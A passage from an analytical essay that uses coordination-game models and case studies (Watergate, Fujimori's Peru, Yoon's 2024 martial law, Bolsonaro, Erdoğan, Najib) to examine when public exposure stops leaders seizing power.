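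c can be read as the chance of success a resister needs to break even. If she would gain 3 from success and lose 2 from failure, c is 2 ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.4. If surveillance makes punishment so much likelier that she would lose 7 from failure, c rises to 7 ÷ (3 + 7), or 0.7. Outrage lowers c by raising the gain from success, but that gain would have to rise from 3 to 10.5 to bring c back down to 0.4.

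The regime's strength is θ (theta), the share of people who must resist for the grab to fail. Suppose first that θ is 0.5 and that this is common knowledge. If everyone expects everyone else to resist, they all do, and the grab fails. If everyone expects everyone else to stay at home, nobody resists, and the grab succeeds. Both outcomes are stable, and the model doesn't determine which will occur.

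The uncertainty disappears when people know slightly less. Suppose each person has her own very accurate but imperfect estimate of θ, and there is no strong shared view to fall back on. Someone who estimates 1.05 thinks the grab can't fail and stays at home. Someone who estimates 0.95 thinks it could fail, but only if nearly everyone resists, and many others probably have estimates above 1. She stays at home too, which discourages people who estimate 0.9, and so on down. The same reasoning works upward from estimates so low that the regime would collapse unaided. People with those estimates resist confidently, which encourages people with slightly higher estimates to join them.

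The two chains meet at the person who is exactly undecided. Everyone with a lower estimate than hers will resist, but she can't tell whether her estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so any share of resisters between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to her. To her, the chance that the share reaches θ is 1 − θ. She is undecided only if this chance equals c, so θ must equal 1 − c. The grab fails if θ is below 1 − c and succeeds if it is above.

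The dividing line is 0.6 when c is 0.4, and 0.3 when c is 0.7. The table compares these results with what would happen if everyone were certain that everyone else would resist.

| Share needed to stop the grab (θ) | c = 0.4 | c = 0.7 | Everyone expects everyone to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.5 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| 0.8 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| 1.1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

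In the second row, the grab succeeds because of surveillance, even though surveillance doesn't make the plotters any stronger. Half the population could still stop them, but people now need better odds before they will try. In the third row, resisting is less dangerous, but the grab still succeeds because too few people trust the rest to turn out. It would fail if it were common knowledge that everyone would resist.

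In the last row, publicity would make no difference, because when θ is above 1 the grab succeeds even if everyone resists. This is a formal way of describing decisive capability. Plotters could gain it by acquiring overwhelming weapons, or because AI has replaced the people who could have refused to cooperate.

The dividing line at 1 − c holds only while people rely mostly on their private estimates. Angeletos and colleagues show that there is a single outcome only if the precision of private information is at least α² ÷ 2π, where α is the precision of the shared view. Precision is one divided by the square of the typical error. If the shared view is typically wrong by 0.1, private estimates must be wrong by no more than about 0.025. If public news halves the shared error to 0.05, the limit on private errors falls to a quarter of that, about 0.006. When private information is less precise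 than this, there can again be more than one stable outcome, because people who rely on the same source can guess what the others are thinking. A dramatic disclosure can therefore make the result harder to predict, even though everyone is better informed.

### When publicity helps the plotters

Public news can also lead people to give in together. Chwe observes that royal processions and public ceremonies help keep rulers in power, partly because each spectator sees how many others have come. A military parade after a coup works the same way.

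The equations of Angeletos and colleagues can show how large the effect might be. Suppose the cost is 0.4, private estimates have a typical error of 0.05, and the shared view has a typical error of 0.2. If the shared view puts the regime's strength at 0.5, any regime weaker than about 0.69 falls. If a parade raises the shared view to 0.8, only regimes weaker than about 0.41 fall. A regime whose real strength is 0.5 would collapse in the first case and survive in the second, with the same soldiers and opponents. The figures are only illustrative, but they explain why people seizing power often put on a show of force that they don't need militarily.

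The show can backfire by rallying opponents, as South Korea's president found after he declared martial law on television in 2024.

People may discount a parade because they know who staged it. Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, models citizens who know that the regime may be exaggerating its strength but can't tell by how much, and propaganda can still help the regime. The working-paper version separates the quantity of information from its reliability. Once citizens have enough information, more of it improves the regime's chances, while greater reliability can reduce them. A given percentage rise in reliability has twice the effect of the same rise in quantity, so a communications revolution that raised both by the same percentage would on balance hurt the regime. If AI instead filled the news with convincing material of doubtful origin, quantity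 would rise while reliability fell, and in the model both changes would help the regime. The factor of two is derived from the model, not measured in any real country.

Suppressing news is risky for a regime too. In a model by Shadmehr and Bernhardt, a ruler censors only news that is bad enough to be worth hiding. Citizens who know that journalists are good at finding things out become suspicious when they hear nothing, so the ruler has to let moderately bad news through to make silence less suspicious. *In Autocracies, a Little Media Freedom Can Go a Long Way* (Macias, Rivera and Gleditsch, 2022) reports that even partial media freedom can make a major difference to non-violent mobilisation, because people in autocracies often don't know what others think or plan to do.

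Which side a free press helps depends on who is trying to take power from whom. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin 2021) models a ruler who may be good or bad, an officer who may overthrow him, and citizens who may protest, either against the ruler if there is no coup or to restore him if there is one. The protest succeeds if its cost is less than (1 − θ) times what citizens expect to gain from it. This is the same rule as before when the gain is 1, but the gain now depends on what citizens think of the ruler they would be restoring.

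In one illustration, citizens think there is a 40% chance that the ruler is bad. With no officer threatening him and no free press, he is certain to survive, because citizens think he is probably good and have no reason to protest. A press that always revealed the truth about him would cut his chance of survival to 80%. But if an officer is willing to stage a coup, such a press raises the ruler's chance of survival from 10% to 60%. Few people will take risks for a ruler they are so unsure about, but one whom the press shows to be good has enough support to deter the officer. Exposure is therefore most useful against a coup when people also have good reason to want the existing government back.

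Officers usually know more about a ruler than the public does. Boleslavsky and colleagues show that citizens in this case see a coup as evidence that the ruler is bad, because they know officers have more reason to remove a bad one. Fewer people then defend him. Real plotters exploit this by claiming to have acted on secret evidence of treason or corruption.

Failed resistance is another kind of public news that favours the plotters. In the version of the regime-change game in which people can try repeatedly, Angeletos and colleagues show that people learn from a regime's survival that it is not among the weakest. If the first attempt would have toppled any regime with a strength below 0.6, people now know that this one is at least that strong. It then becomes reasonable for nobody to try again. A second attempt requires substantial new information, and the larger the first attempt was, the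 more it requires. If an early leak brings a small crowd into the streets and the crowd goes home, the harm to later resistance is limited, but the defeat of a general strike may discourage people for years.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, only people who resist benefit if resistance succeeds. But someone who stays home also gets to live in a free country if enough others take the risk. Boleslavsky and colleagues deal with this by assuming that protesters get extra satisfaction from having taken part, as some people certainly do. If that satisfaction is small, the gain from resisting is smaller relative to the risk than in the simple calculation, and power grabs succeed more often.

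It also counts everyone equally, so it leaves out enforcers. A judge, a police chief or the commander of the capital's garrison can do more than thousands of demonstrators, and can make resisting safer for everyone else by promising them protection. Enforcers can also come from abroad. According to Singh, the apparent coup in Lesotho failed because South Africa sent the prime minister home with an armed police escort, and nobody knows what the people of Lesotho thought about it.

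Leaders are missing from the model for the same reason. Everyone in it moves at once, so nobody can be seen going first. Orbach describes a mutiny in Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers occupied much of the city centre and some undecided commanders were starting to think the mutineers would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the mutiny and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. After that, hardly any officer needed to guess what his colleagues would do, because they all regarded the emperor's word as final. One person whom everybody watches can settle how others will act when private guesses would leave it uncertain, which is also why plotters try to arrest such people first.

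The most serious omission for a power grab is that plotters can make resistance harder over time. In the basic game θ is fixed, and even in the repeated version people only learn more about it. Real plotters spend their first weeks raising θ by replacing officers, disarming the police and taking over the payroll. They also raise c through arrests and surveillance. Suppose θ begins at 0.5 and c at 0.4, so that the grab would fail if people responded at once. If a month of purges raises θ to 0.55 and c to 0.5, the dividing line drops to 0.5, below θ, and the grab succeeds, even though just over half the population could still have stopped it.

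## Political cases where exposure stopped the wrongdoers

Opponents have sometimes acted before wrongdoers could secure their hold on power. Exposure helped end the presidencies of Richard Nixon in the United States, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea. All three were elected and then abused their office against people who could check them, though only Fujimori and Yoon sent soldiers against a legislature. Brazil's 2022 plot, by contrast, failed because military commanders rejected it before the public knew about it.

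### Watergate, 1972 to 1974

On 17 June 1972 police caught five burglars in the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. They were working for President Nixon's re-election campaign. Six days later Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to limit its investigation, on the pretext of national security. His aides also paid the burglars to keep quiet.

Journalists found out a good deal before the election. On 10 October The Washington Post reported that the FBI saw the break-in as part of a large campaign of spying and sabotage by Nixon's people. Four weeks later Nixon won 49 of the 50 states. The White House had denied the story, which relied heavily on unnamed sources, and only about half of Americans had heard of Watergate. As with Theranos in its first weeks of bad press, outsiders could not tell who was right.

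In 1973 a judge and a Senate committee began using their legal powers to get better evidence. Judge John Sirica threatened the burglars with long sentences, and in March one of them wrote to him that witnesses had lied at the trial. The Senate committee then held televised hearings, at which Nixon's former lawyer, John Dean, accused him of taking part in the cover-up. It was Dean's word against the president's until 16 July, when another former aide, Alexander Butterfield, revealed that Nixon secretly recorded the conversations in his office.

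Nixon spent the next year trying to keep the tapes. On 20 October 1973 he ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding them. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, and the deputy attorney general refused too. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox, and FBI agents sealed the prosecutor's offices. Nixon needed only one willing official, so the two refusals did not stop the order. But the refusals were public, and people sent hundreds of thousands of telegrams to Washington. Within two weeks Nixon had agreed to give up some tapes and accepted a new prosecutor, who asked for more.

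On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that Nixon must hand over the White House tapes. He had appointed three of the eight justices. His lawyer had avoided promising that Nixon would obey, and a split decision might have given him an excuse not to. That same day, Nixon agreed to comply.

On 5 August Nixon released the recording in which he had approved the CIA plan. The ten Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee who had voted against every article of impeachment then said they would support the charge of obstructing justice. On 7 August senior Republicans told him that about 15 senators at most would vote to acquit him, when he needed 34. He resigned on 9 August, four days after releasing the recording but almost 26 months after the burglary.

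Nixon was commander-in-chief until he resigned. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was worried enough to tell military leaders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House, though there is no good evidence that Nixon considered giving one. To stay in office, Nixon needed the support of a third of the Senate, and soldiers could not have secured that for him without a coup.

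Exposure forced Nixon out of a second term he badly wanted to finish, but it took 26 months from the Watergate break-in. The delay did not matter much because he was not becoming harder to remove. His approval rating fell from nearly 70% to about 25%, while Congress and the courts kept all their powers. Someone who spent those 26 months equipping an army with loyal machines would have been much harder to remove at the end than at the beginning.

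### Peru, 2000

Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990, and in 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections later resumed, but his secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, controlled much of the state through bribery. Montesinos kept receipts, made people sign contracts and filmed himself handing over cash. The films ensured that anyone who betrayed him would be ruined along with him, and they also made it very risky for Fujimori to dismiss him.

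With these records, researchers could compare what the regime paid for different kinds of cooperation. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) collected figures for 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to secure Fujimori a third term.

| | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 each | $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 each | Under $300,000 |
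| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for each of the three largest | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because records for many of them are missing, but the gap is so large that better data would hardly change the comparison. Montesinos paid a single channel five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. Channel 2 agreed, for $500,000 a month, to let him review each day's news before it aired and to broadcast nothing political without his written approval.

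McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the regime. The regime's own people seem to have agreed. "If we do not control the television we do not do anything," a general told a meeting with Montesinos in 1999.

The prices also reflect how easily Montesinos could replace each seller. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five to stay and inform for him. That left 52 others to approach if anyone asked for too much. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But he had to buy every widely watched TV channel, because a single channel he hadn't bought could reveal what the others were hiding, so each owner could hold out for a large sum. Owners were also richer than judges, although several were deep in debt, which should have made them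 cheaper to bribe.

By 1997 the government had moved 73% of judges to provisional posts from which it could dismiss them, which left them little to bargain with. Montesinos could therefore bribe them cheaply even if an independent court would have been a threat to him. The size of the bribes shows which check was hardest to buy after the regime had already weakened the others.

Still, there is good reason to think television mattered most. McMillan and Zoido point out that a broadcast can make an abuse common knowledge. In their simple model, Montesinos benefits from controlling the media alone, and benefits more if he also controls the judges, but he gains nothing from controlling only the judges.

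Earlier exposure had not brought the regime down. In 1997 Channel 2, then under a different owner, Baruch Ivcher, reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos earned far more than his salary. By law only citizens could own a channel, so the government took away the citizenship of Ivcher, an immigrant from Israel, and a friendly judge handed control to other shareholders. People demonstrated in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the treatment of the press. Fujimori still won his third term in May 2000, in an election that many people thought he had rigged.

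On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played one of Montesinos's own videos at a press conference. It showed him paying $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, who had left the opposition for Fujimori's party. Montesinos ordered the channels he had bribed to play the story down. But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers, and it showed the video repeatedly. The other channels then broadcast it, perhaps because their owners thought too many people already knew. Kouri went on television to say the money was a personal loan, which probably spread the news further.

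Two days after the press conference, Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand and promised to abolish the intelligence service. Montesinos had filled the army's high command with allies and might have been able to resist, but the commanders said nothing for several days and then endorsed Fujimori's decision. Members of Congress deserted the government, and by mid-November the opposition controlled the chamber. Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan a little under ten weeks after the video appeared. Congress refused the resignation and dismissed him instead.

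The video succeeded where Ivcher's reports had failed partly because it proved what people had only suspected. It also broke the alliance at the top. Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who answered that he could "set the prairie on fire," presumably by releasing his other videos. More than 1,400 people later faced criminal charges over the network. Blackmail had held the network together while the videos were secret, but once the first one was out, each of these people had to wonder whether theirs would be next and had good reason to abandon the regime early.

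The television broadcasts gave Congress and the army much more reason to abandon Fujimori. McMillan and Zoido write that television toppled him, but that gives it a little too much credit, because the disputed election had already cost him support at home and abroad, and his fall also depended on Congress and the army.

### South Korea, 2024

Yoon announced his own power grab by declaring martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He claimed that the opposition, which had a majority in the National Assembly, was plotting to overthrow the state. A decree then banned all political activity and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*.

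South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. The Assembly has 300 members, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could meet. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, about 1,900 police officers blocked the way in, and more than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, livestreamed his rush to the building and asked citizens to defend it. Many came and stood in the soldiers' way. Just after 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers, including some from President Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in at about 4:30 a.m.

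He had tried hard to prevent the vote. The Constitutional Court later found that he telephoned the national police chief six times and ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members arrived (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). He also had loyal men in the army, police and intelligence services, where he had appointed former pupils of his old high school to senior posts, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute.

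Many people lower in the chain of command were slow to carry out orders. A colonel responsible for Seoul's airspace refused entry to the special forces' helicopters three times because nobody would clearly explain their mission. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), this delayed them by more than 40 minutes. A brigade commander kept live ammunition from his soldiers and ordered them to avoid contact with civilians. In The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*, an opposition aide said the troops seemed to deliberately ignore lawmakers as they entered.

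The delay mattered because the margin was small. The soldiers had about an hour between their arrival and the vote. If they had arrived 40 minutes earlier, they would have found fewer lawmakers inside and had more time to remove them. If 40 of the 190 lawmakers had failed to get in, the Assembly could not have passed the motion.

### Publicity, reluctant soldiers and a legislature that could meet

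Observers disagree about what saved South Korean democracy that night. GIGA credits the swift resistance of opposition parties and civil society, and warns that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* (2024) credits the soldiers' self-restraint. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* puts more weight on the Assembly's ability to meet, and on the difficulty of controlling information when lawmakers and citizens can reach one another instantly. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to public resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

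Events elsewhere that night help separate these explanations. Yoon also sent soldiers to the National Election Commission, which he believed or claimed had covered up election fraud. He sent more troops to its three buildings than to the Assembly. They took control, confiscated the phones of staff on duty and photographed or otherwise recorded the computer systems. They belonged to the same armed forces as the soldiers at the Assembly, and the whole country had heard the same announcement, but no large crowd stood in their way and nobody inside could end martial law by voting. Publicity alone did not protect the commission. The comparison is imperfect, because soldiers find it easier to accept holding an office at night than dragging out elected politicians.

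Publicity also only partly explains the soldiers' reluctance. The colonel objected to orders that made no sense to him, and field commanders had received little more than instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly." The plotters had met in secret for months and could hardly have briefed every pilot and air controller without risking a leak, so the need for secrecy probably damaged the operation before anyone exposed it. The crowd and cameras at the Assembly then gave the soldiers another reason to hold back, because obeying Yoon would have meant hurting unarmed people in front of the nation.

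The Assembly's lawful vote would not have been enough if soldiers and officials had not accepted it. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution by the Assembly in 1952. In 2024 soldiers and officials treated the vote as final, even though Yoon took another three and a half hours to concede. In terms of the regime-change game, their passivity made resistance less dangerous, and the vote gave everyone the same reason to expect the attempt to fail.

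Publicity seems to have been necessary because it brought the lawmakers and the crowd to the building in time, but the lawmakers also had to be able to get in. If soldiers had sealed the Assembly before the broadcast, 190 politicians would have been left in the street with no way to hold a valid vote. *Making Sense* states confidently that the public would then have forced an end to martial law within days or weeks. That is possible, but the army could have used that time to arrest opposition leaders and silence the press. The court that convicted Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, in January 2026 found that he and the interior minister had discussed cutting off power and water to media companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Suk-yeol's 12·3 Rebellion Was a Palace Coup*.

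In August 2024 an opposition lawmaker, Kim Min-seok, warned that martial law was coming. Most people dismissed this as party politics, though planning had begun by March. The warning may have helped the opposition react quickly in December, but it didn't stop Yoon from declaring martial law.

### Removing and punishing Yoon

Yoon remained president after martial law ended, and removing him took four more months. On 7 December an impeachment motion failed because most of his party stayed away. A week later 204 lawmakers voted to impeach him, only four more than the two-thirds required. Hundreds of presidential bodyguards then shielded him in his residence and blocked one attempt to arrest him. Investigators did not take him into custody until 15 January 2025.

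Three of the Constitutional Court's nine seats were empty when it received the case. Removal takes six votes, so a single dissent could then have kept Yoon in office. After much argument, the acting president filled two of the seats, and on 4 April all eight justices voted to remove Yoon.

Opposition to Yoon was broadest at the beginning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), leaders of his own party at first repudiated the decision to send troops to the Assembly. Over the next few months more conservative groups rallied to him, and in January a mob of his supporters stormed a courthouse. Fortunately, the most important decision, the Assembly's vote to lift martial law, came within hours, before this support had grown.

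The criminal courts have since been dealing with his punishment:

- In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The judges held that an unlawful declaration of martial law was not enough for this crime, and that the decisive act was sending the army to stop the Assembly from functioning, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026)).
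- In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included using his bodyguards to resist arrest. This was the first final ruling against him, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).
- In November 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge (The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026)).
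- On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23. Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea in the hope of provoking an attack that would justify martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports.

The drone case concerns the preparation for martial law. Investigators established the purpose of the flights only after martial law had failed, so exposing it could lead to Yoon's punishment but could not have stopped him.

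### Brazil, where the commanders refused first

Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on 30 October 2022. He had spent much of the previous two years claiming that the voting machines were unsafe. In the weeks after his defeat, he and the heads of the armed forces privately discussed a draft decree that would have let him overturn the result. The navy's commander, Almir Garnier, offered his support, according to the other two commanders. Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior of the air force refused. Baptista Junior later testified that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him, though Freire Gomes remembered the warning as milder.

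The army was by far the largest of the three services, so the plot had little chance without it. Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, and many called on the army to intervene. The army did not take their side, and security forces cleared the buildings that evening.

The public learned most of the story much later. Police found a version of the decree in a former minister's home in January 2023, and the Supreme Court released the commanders' testimony in March 2024. In November 2024 police disclosed that some of the plotters had also planned to kill Lula, his running mate and a Supreme Court judge. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison.

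Exposure therefore cannot explain why the plot failed. It made the trial possible, and the trial may deter others. The plotters tried to use publicity to change the commanders' minds. Serving officers circulated an open letter that pressured the army's commander. Bolsonaro's running mate, a retired general, urged allies to attack Freire Gomes and Baptista Junior as traitors, but neither man gave way.

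Public knowledge may have played some part. The commanders knew that Brazil's electoral court had declared a winner and that foreign governments had recognised him within hours. They must also have known that they would have to defend a coup in public. But they did not need a journalist to tell them about the plot, because Bolsonaro had to ask for their help. A plotter with an automated army might not need to ask any commander for help.

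### What the halted cases share

The evidence against Nixon, Fujimori and Yoon came from the wrongdoers themselves. Nixon made the tapes, Fujimori's intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos filmed the bribes, and Yoon declared martial law on television. This avoided months of argument about whether the evidence was real. Exposure had much less effect when the accused could still deny the story, as they could with The Washington Post's early reporting, Ivcher's broadcasts and Kim Min-seok's warning.

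Each president also depended on a legislature he could not replace in time. Nixon needed 34 senators, Fujimori needed a majority in Congress, and Yoon needed to keep the Assembly from gathering 151 members. These legislatures had no troops, but their decisions worked because soldiers and officials accepted them as final, much as Japanese officers accepted the emperor's order in 1936. In all three countries, some members of the president's own party turned against him, which made it hard to dismiss the result as a victory for his enemies.

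None of the three could rely on the forces he nominally commanded. Nixon apparently never tried to use the army, Montesinos's generals would not fight for him, and Yoon's loyal commanders could not get their subordinates to act quickly. It is hard to say how much of this was due to exposure. An army unwilling to shoot civilians after a scandal was probably unwilling before it, and exposure may only have forced the president to discover this.

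The response was fast enough each time, but the required speed varied enormously. Congress could take two years over Nixon because he was growing weaker. South Korea's lawmakers had perhaps an hour or two to stop Yoon, who would probably have won if they had moved at the pace of the Watergate investigation.

These similarities come from cases chosen because the wrongdoers lost, so they can't show how often exposure works. A ruler who first disables the legislature may survive the same publicity. When Fujimori closed Congress in 1992, he too announced it on television, with tanks already in the streets, and he stayed in power for another eight years.

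## Political cases where exposure did not stop them

Fujimori's success in 1992 was more typical than his fall in 2000. Political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders between 1945 and Yoon's attempt in December 2024. In an article that Asia Times republished that month, they report that more than four in five succeeded, compared with only about half of ordinary coups, in which soldiers or other insiders try to remove the leader.

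### How often self-coups succeed

A president who closes a legislature can't hide it. If publicity alone were enough to stop self-coups, hardly any would succeed. Ordinary coups also become public once they begin, so publicity doesn't explain why self-coups succeed more often. A more likely reason is that a sitting leader already commands the army, so officers who resist have to disobey their lawful superior.

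Chin and Wright find that when self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party elites defect. Large crowds can make officers nervous enough to defect, and foreign condemnation can help. Yoon acted without the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright describe as very unusual. Two earlier South Korean rulers carried out successful self-coups, Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980.

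Other researchers have produced quite different figures. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) found only 31 self-coups of any kind since 1951, and most of those in presidential democracies failed. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) counts leaders who tried to stay beyond their original term, including some who used formally legal methods. Powell and Thyne's list, the standard one for ordinary coups, uses the seven-day test of success.

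| Source | What it counts | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | Self-coups by elected leaders | 46 | Over 80% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in democracies | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in dictatorships | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Zhu | Leaders extending their terms | 83 | 64 (77%) |
| Powell and Thyne | Ordinary coups | 491 | 245 (50%) |

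Much of the disagreement is about which attempts count as failures. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador entered the legislature with armed soldiers and police to demand that it approve a loan. The Supreme Court ruled against him and he withdrew his threat, so Pion-Berlin and colleagues count the attempt as a failure. But he got the power anyway. His party won a majority the following year and dismissed the court's constitutional judges, and in 2024 he won a second consecutive term that the constitution had seemed to forbid.

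*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) has the largest count, combining eight earlier datasets with new research. It lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, by dictators as well as elected leaders, and another 90 incidents that did not fully meet the definition. Goldsmith notes that researchers disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened, so no success rate in this field is very precise. For an elected leader who has already begun a self-coup, Chin and Wright's figure is probably the best starting point, because nine cases are too few to outweigh 46.

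The nine cases can still be used to compare leaders who succeeded with those who failed. Except in El Salvador, every leader in a democracy who failed lacked the army's support, while those who shut down another branch of government had it. Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing decides the outcome. That is mostly right, but armies also respond to what others do. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the Supreme Court, and Congress then voted to depose him. The army withdrew its support only when he refused to leave.

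### Leaders choose when to try

All these figures describe attempted self-coups, and leaders don't attempt them at random. In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu, 2024), plotters of ordinary coups follow the same break-even rule as resisters in the regime-change game. A plotter who would gain B from success and lose C from failure attempts a coup only if the chance of success is greater than C ÷ (B + C).

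Since nobody can measure B or C, Zhu treats them as roughly equal, which makes the threshold 50%. Zhu points out that 49.9% of coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because if every plotter waited for at least even odds, some would have much better odds, and the overall success rate would be well above 50%. Many plotters must therefore overestimate their chances or accept worse ones. But Zhu is surely right that plotters are selective, since attempts occurred in only about 4% of the more than 12,000 country-years since 1950.

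Because of this selection, exposure can be a strong deterrent even if most attempted power grabs succeed. Suppose 50 presidents would like to close their legislatures. Forty expect soldiers to refuse once the order becomes public, so they never give it. The other ten go ahead, and eight succeed. A dataset of attempts would show a success rate of 80%, although the prospect of public resistance had stopped 40 of the 50 presidents. Nobody knows how many real presidents have held back for this reason. But a leader who goes ahead has usually allowed for the publicity already.

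Exposure can also make an attempt more likely. Suppose a president rates staying in power 1 point better than a quiet retirement, and a failed self-coup 4 points worse. He needs an 80% chance of success to justify an attempt, because 4 ÷ (1 + 4) is 0.8. Now suppose a scandal means that he will go to prison when he leaves office, which he rates 3 points worse than retirement. Compared with prison, success would gain him 4 points and failure would lose him only 1, so he now needs just a 20% chance.

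Some leaders have tried to seize power while already facing scandal or removal. Jorge Serrano of Guatemala was under investigation for corruption when he attempted his self-coup in 1993, and Abdurrahman Wahid of Indonesia faced impeachment when he attempted his in 2001. GIGA lists investigations of South Korean President Yoon's wife among the triggers for his declaration of martial law. All three attempts failed, as one would expect of leaders who acted despite poor odds. The danger is greater if the scandal comes out while the leader still has a good chance of succeeding.

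### Turkey, 2013 to 2014

On 17 December 2013, Turkish police investigating corruption detained dozens of people, including the sons of three ministers and the head of the state-owned bank Halkbank. Officers found $4.5 million in shoeboxes at the banker's home. Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called the investigation an attempted coup by followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric in the United States whose movement had many members in the Turkish police and courts.

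The prosecutors depended on the police to make arrests, and the police answered to the interior minister, whose own son was a suspect. The government began removing senior officers the next day and dismissed Istanbul's police chief the day after that. On 25 December three ministers resigned, and one of them said that Erdoğan should resign too. A prosecutor ordered a second round of arrests, reportedly including that of Erdoğan's son Bilal. The police, now under new commanders, did not carry out the order, and the prosecutor was taken off the case the next day. Over the following weeks the government reassigned thousands of police officers and many prosecutors.

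Some courts did resist. In February 2014 parliament gave the justice minister more control over the board that appoints and disciplines judges, and in April the Constitutional Court struck down much of that law. But the ruling was not retroactive, so it left in place the staff changes the minister had already made in those few weeks.

Meanwhile, in late February, someone posted a recording online in which Erdoğan appeared to tell Bilal to get rid of large sums of cash. Erdoğan said it was a fake, and in March the government blocked Twitter and YouTube, but millions of people had already heard the recording. His party still won about 43% of the vote in that month's local elections, a larger share than in the previous local elections, and in August he won the presidency with 52%. Prosecutors dropped the case against 53 suspects in October.

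Many voters credited Erdoğan with years of economic growth. They also had reason to distrust his accusers, because Gülen's followers in the police and courts had helped imprison hundreds of army officers, partly with forged evidence. A voter could believe that the ministers were corrupt and still prefer them to a secretive religious network, so Erdoğan could keep his supporters without proving the recording false.

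Part of the case reached a court he did not control. American agents arrested Reza Zarrab, a gold trader whom Turkish police had detained in 2013, and in 2017 he testified in New York that he had bribed Turkey's former economy minister. A former Turkish policeman who had fled with copies of the evidence also testified. In January 2018 the jury convicted a Halkbank executive, but American prosecutors had no power over who governed Turkey.

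The original wrongdoing was corruption, and Erdoğan held office lawfully. The power grab came in his response, when he brought much of the police and judiciary under his control. Exposure gave him a motive to do this, and because of who had exposed him, it also gave him a justification that many Turks accepted.

### Malaysia, 2015 to 2018

Najib Razak, Malaysia's prime minister, also removed the people who could prosecute him, but he later lost an election. On 2 July 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators looking into 1MDB, a state investment fund whose advisory board Najib chaired, had traced nearly $700 million to his personal bank accounts. The attorney-general, Abdul Gani Patail, was helping to lead a task force of Malaysian agencies that was already investigating.

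In Malaysia the attorney-general decides whether to prosecute, so Najib had to control only one office to block a criminal case. On 28 July the government removed the attorney-general, Abdul Gani, officially because of his health. The same day, Najib dismissed his deputy prime minister, who had criticised his handling of the affair. He also gave government jobs to the chairman and other members of the parliamentary committee investigating 1MDB, which stalled its work. The government suspended two newspapers that had reported on the fund. In January 2016 the new attorney-general said that the money had been a gift from the Saudi royal family and that Najib had committed no crime.

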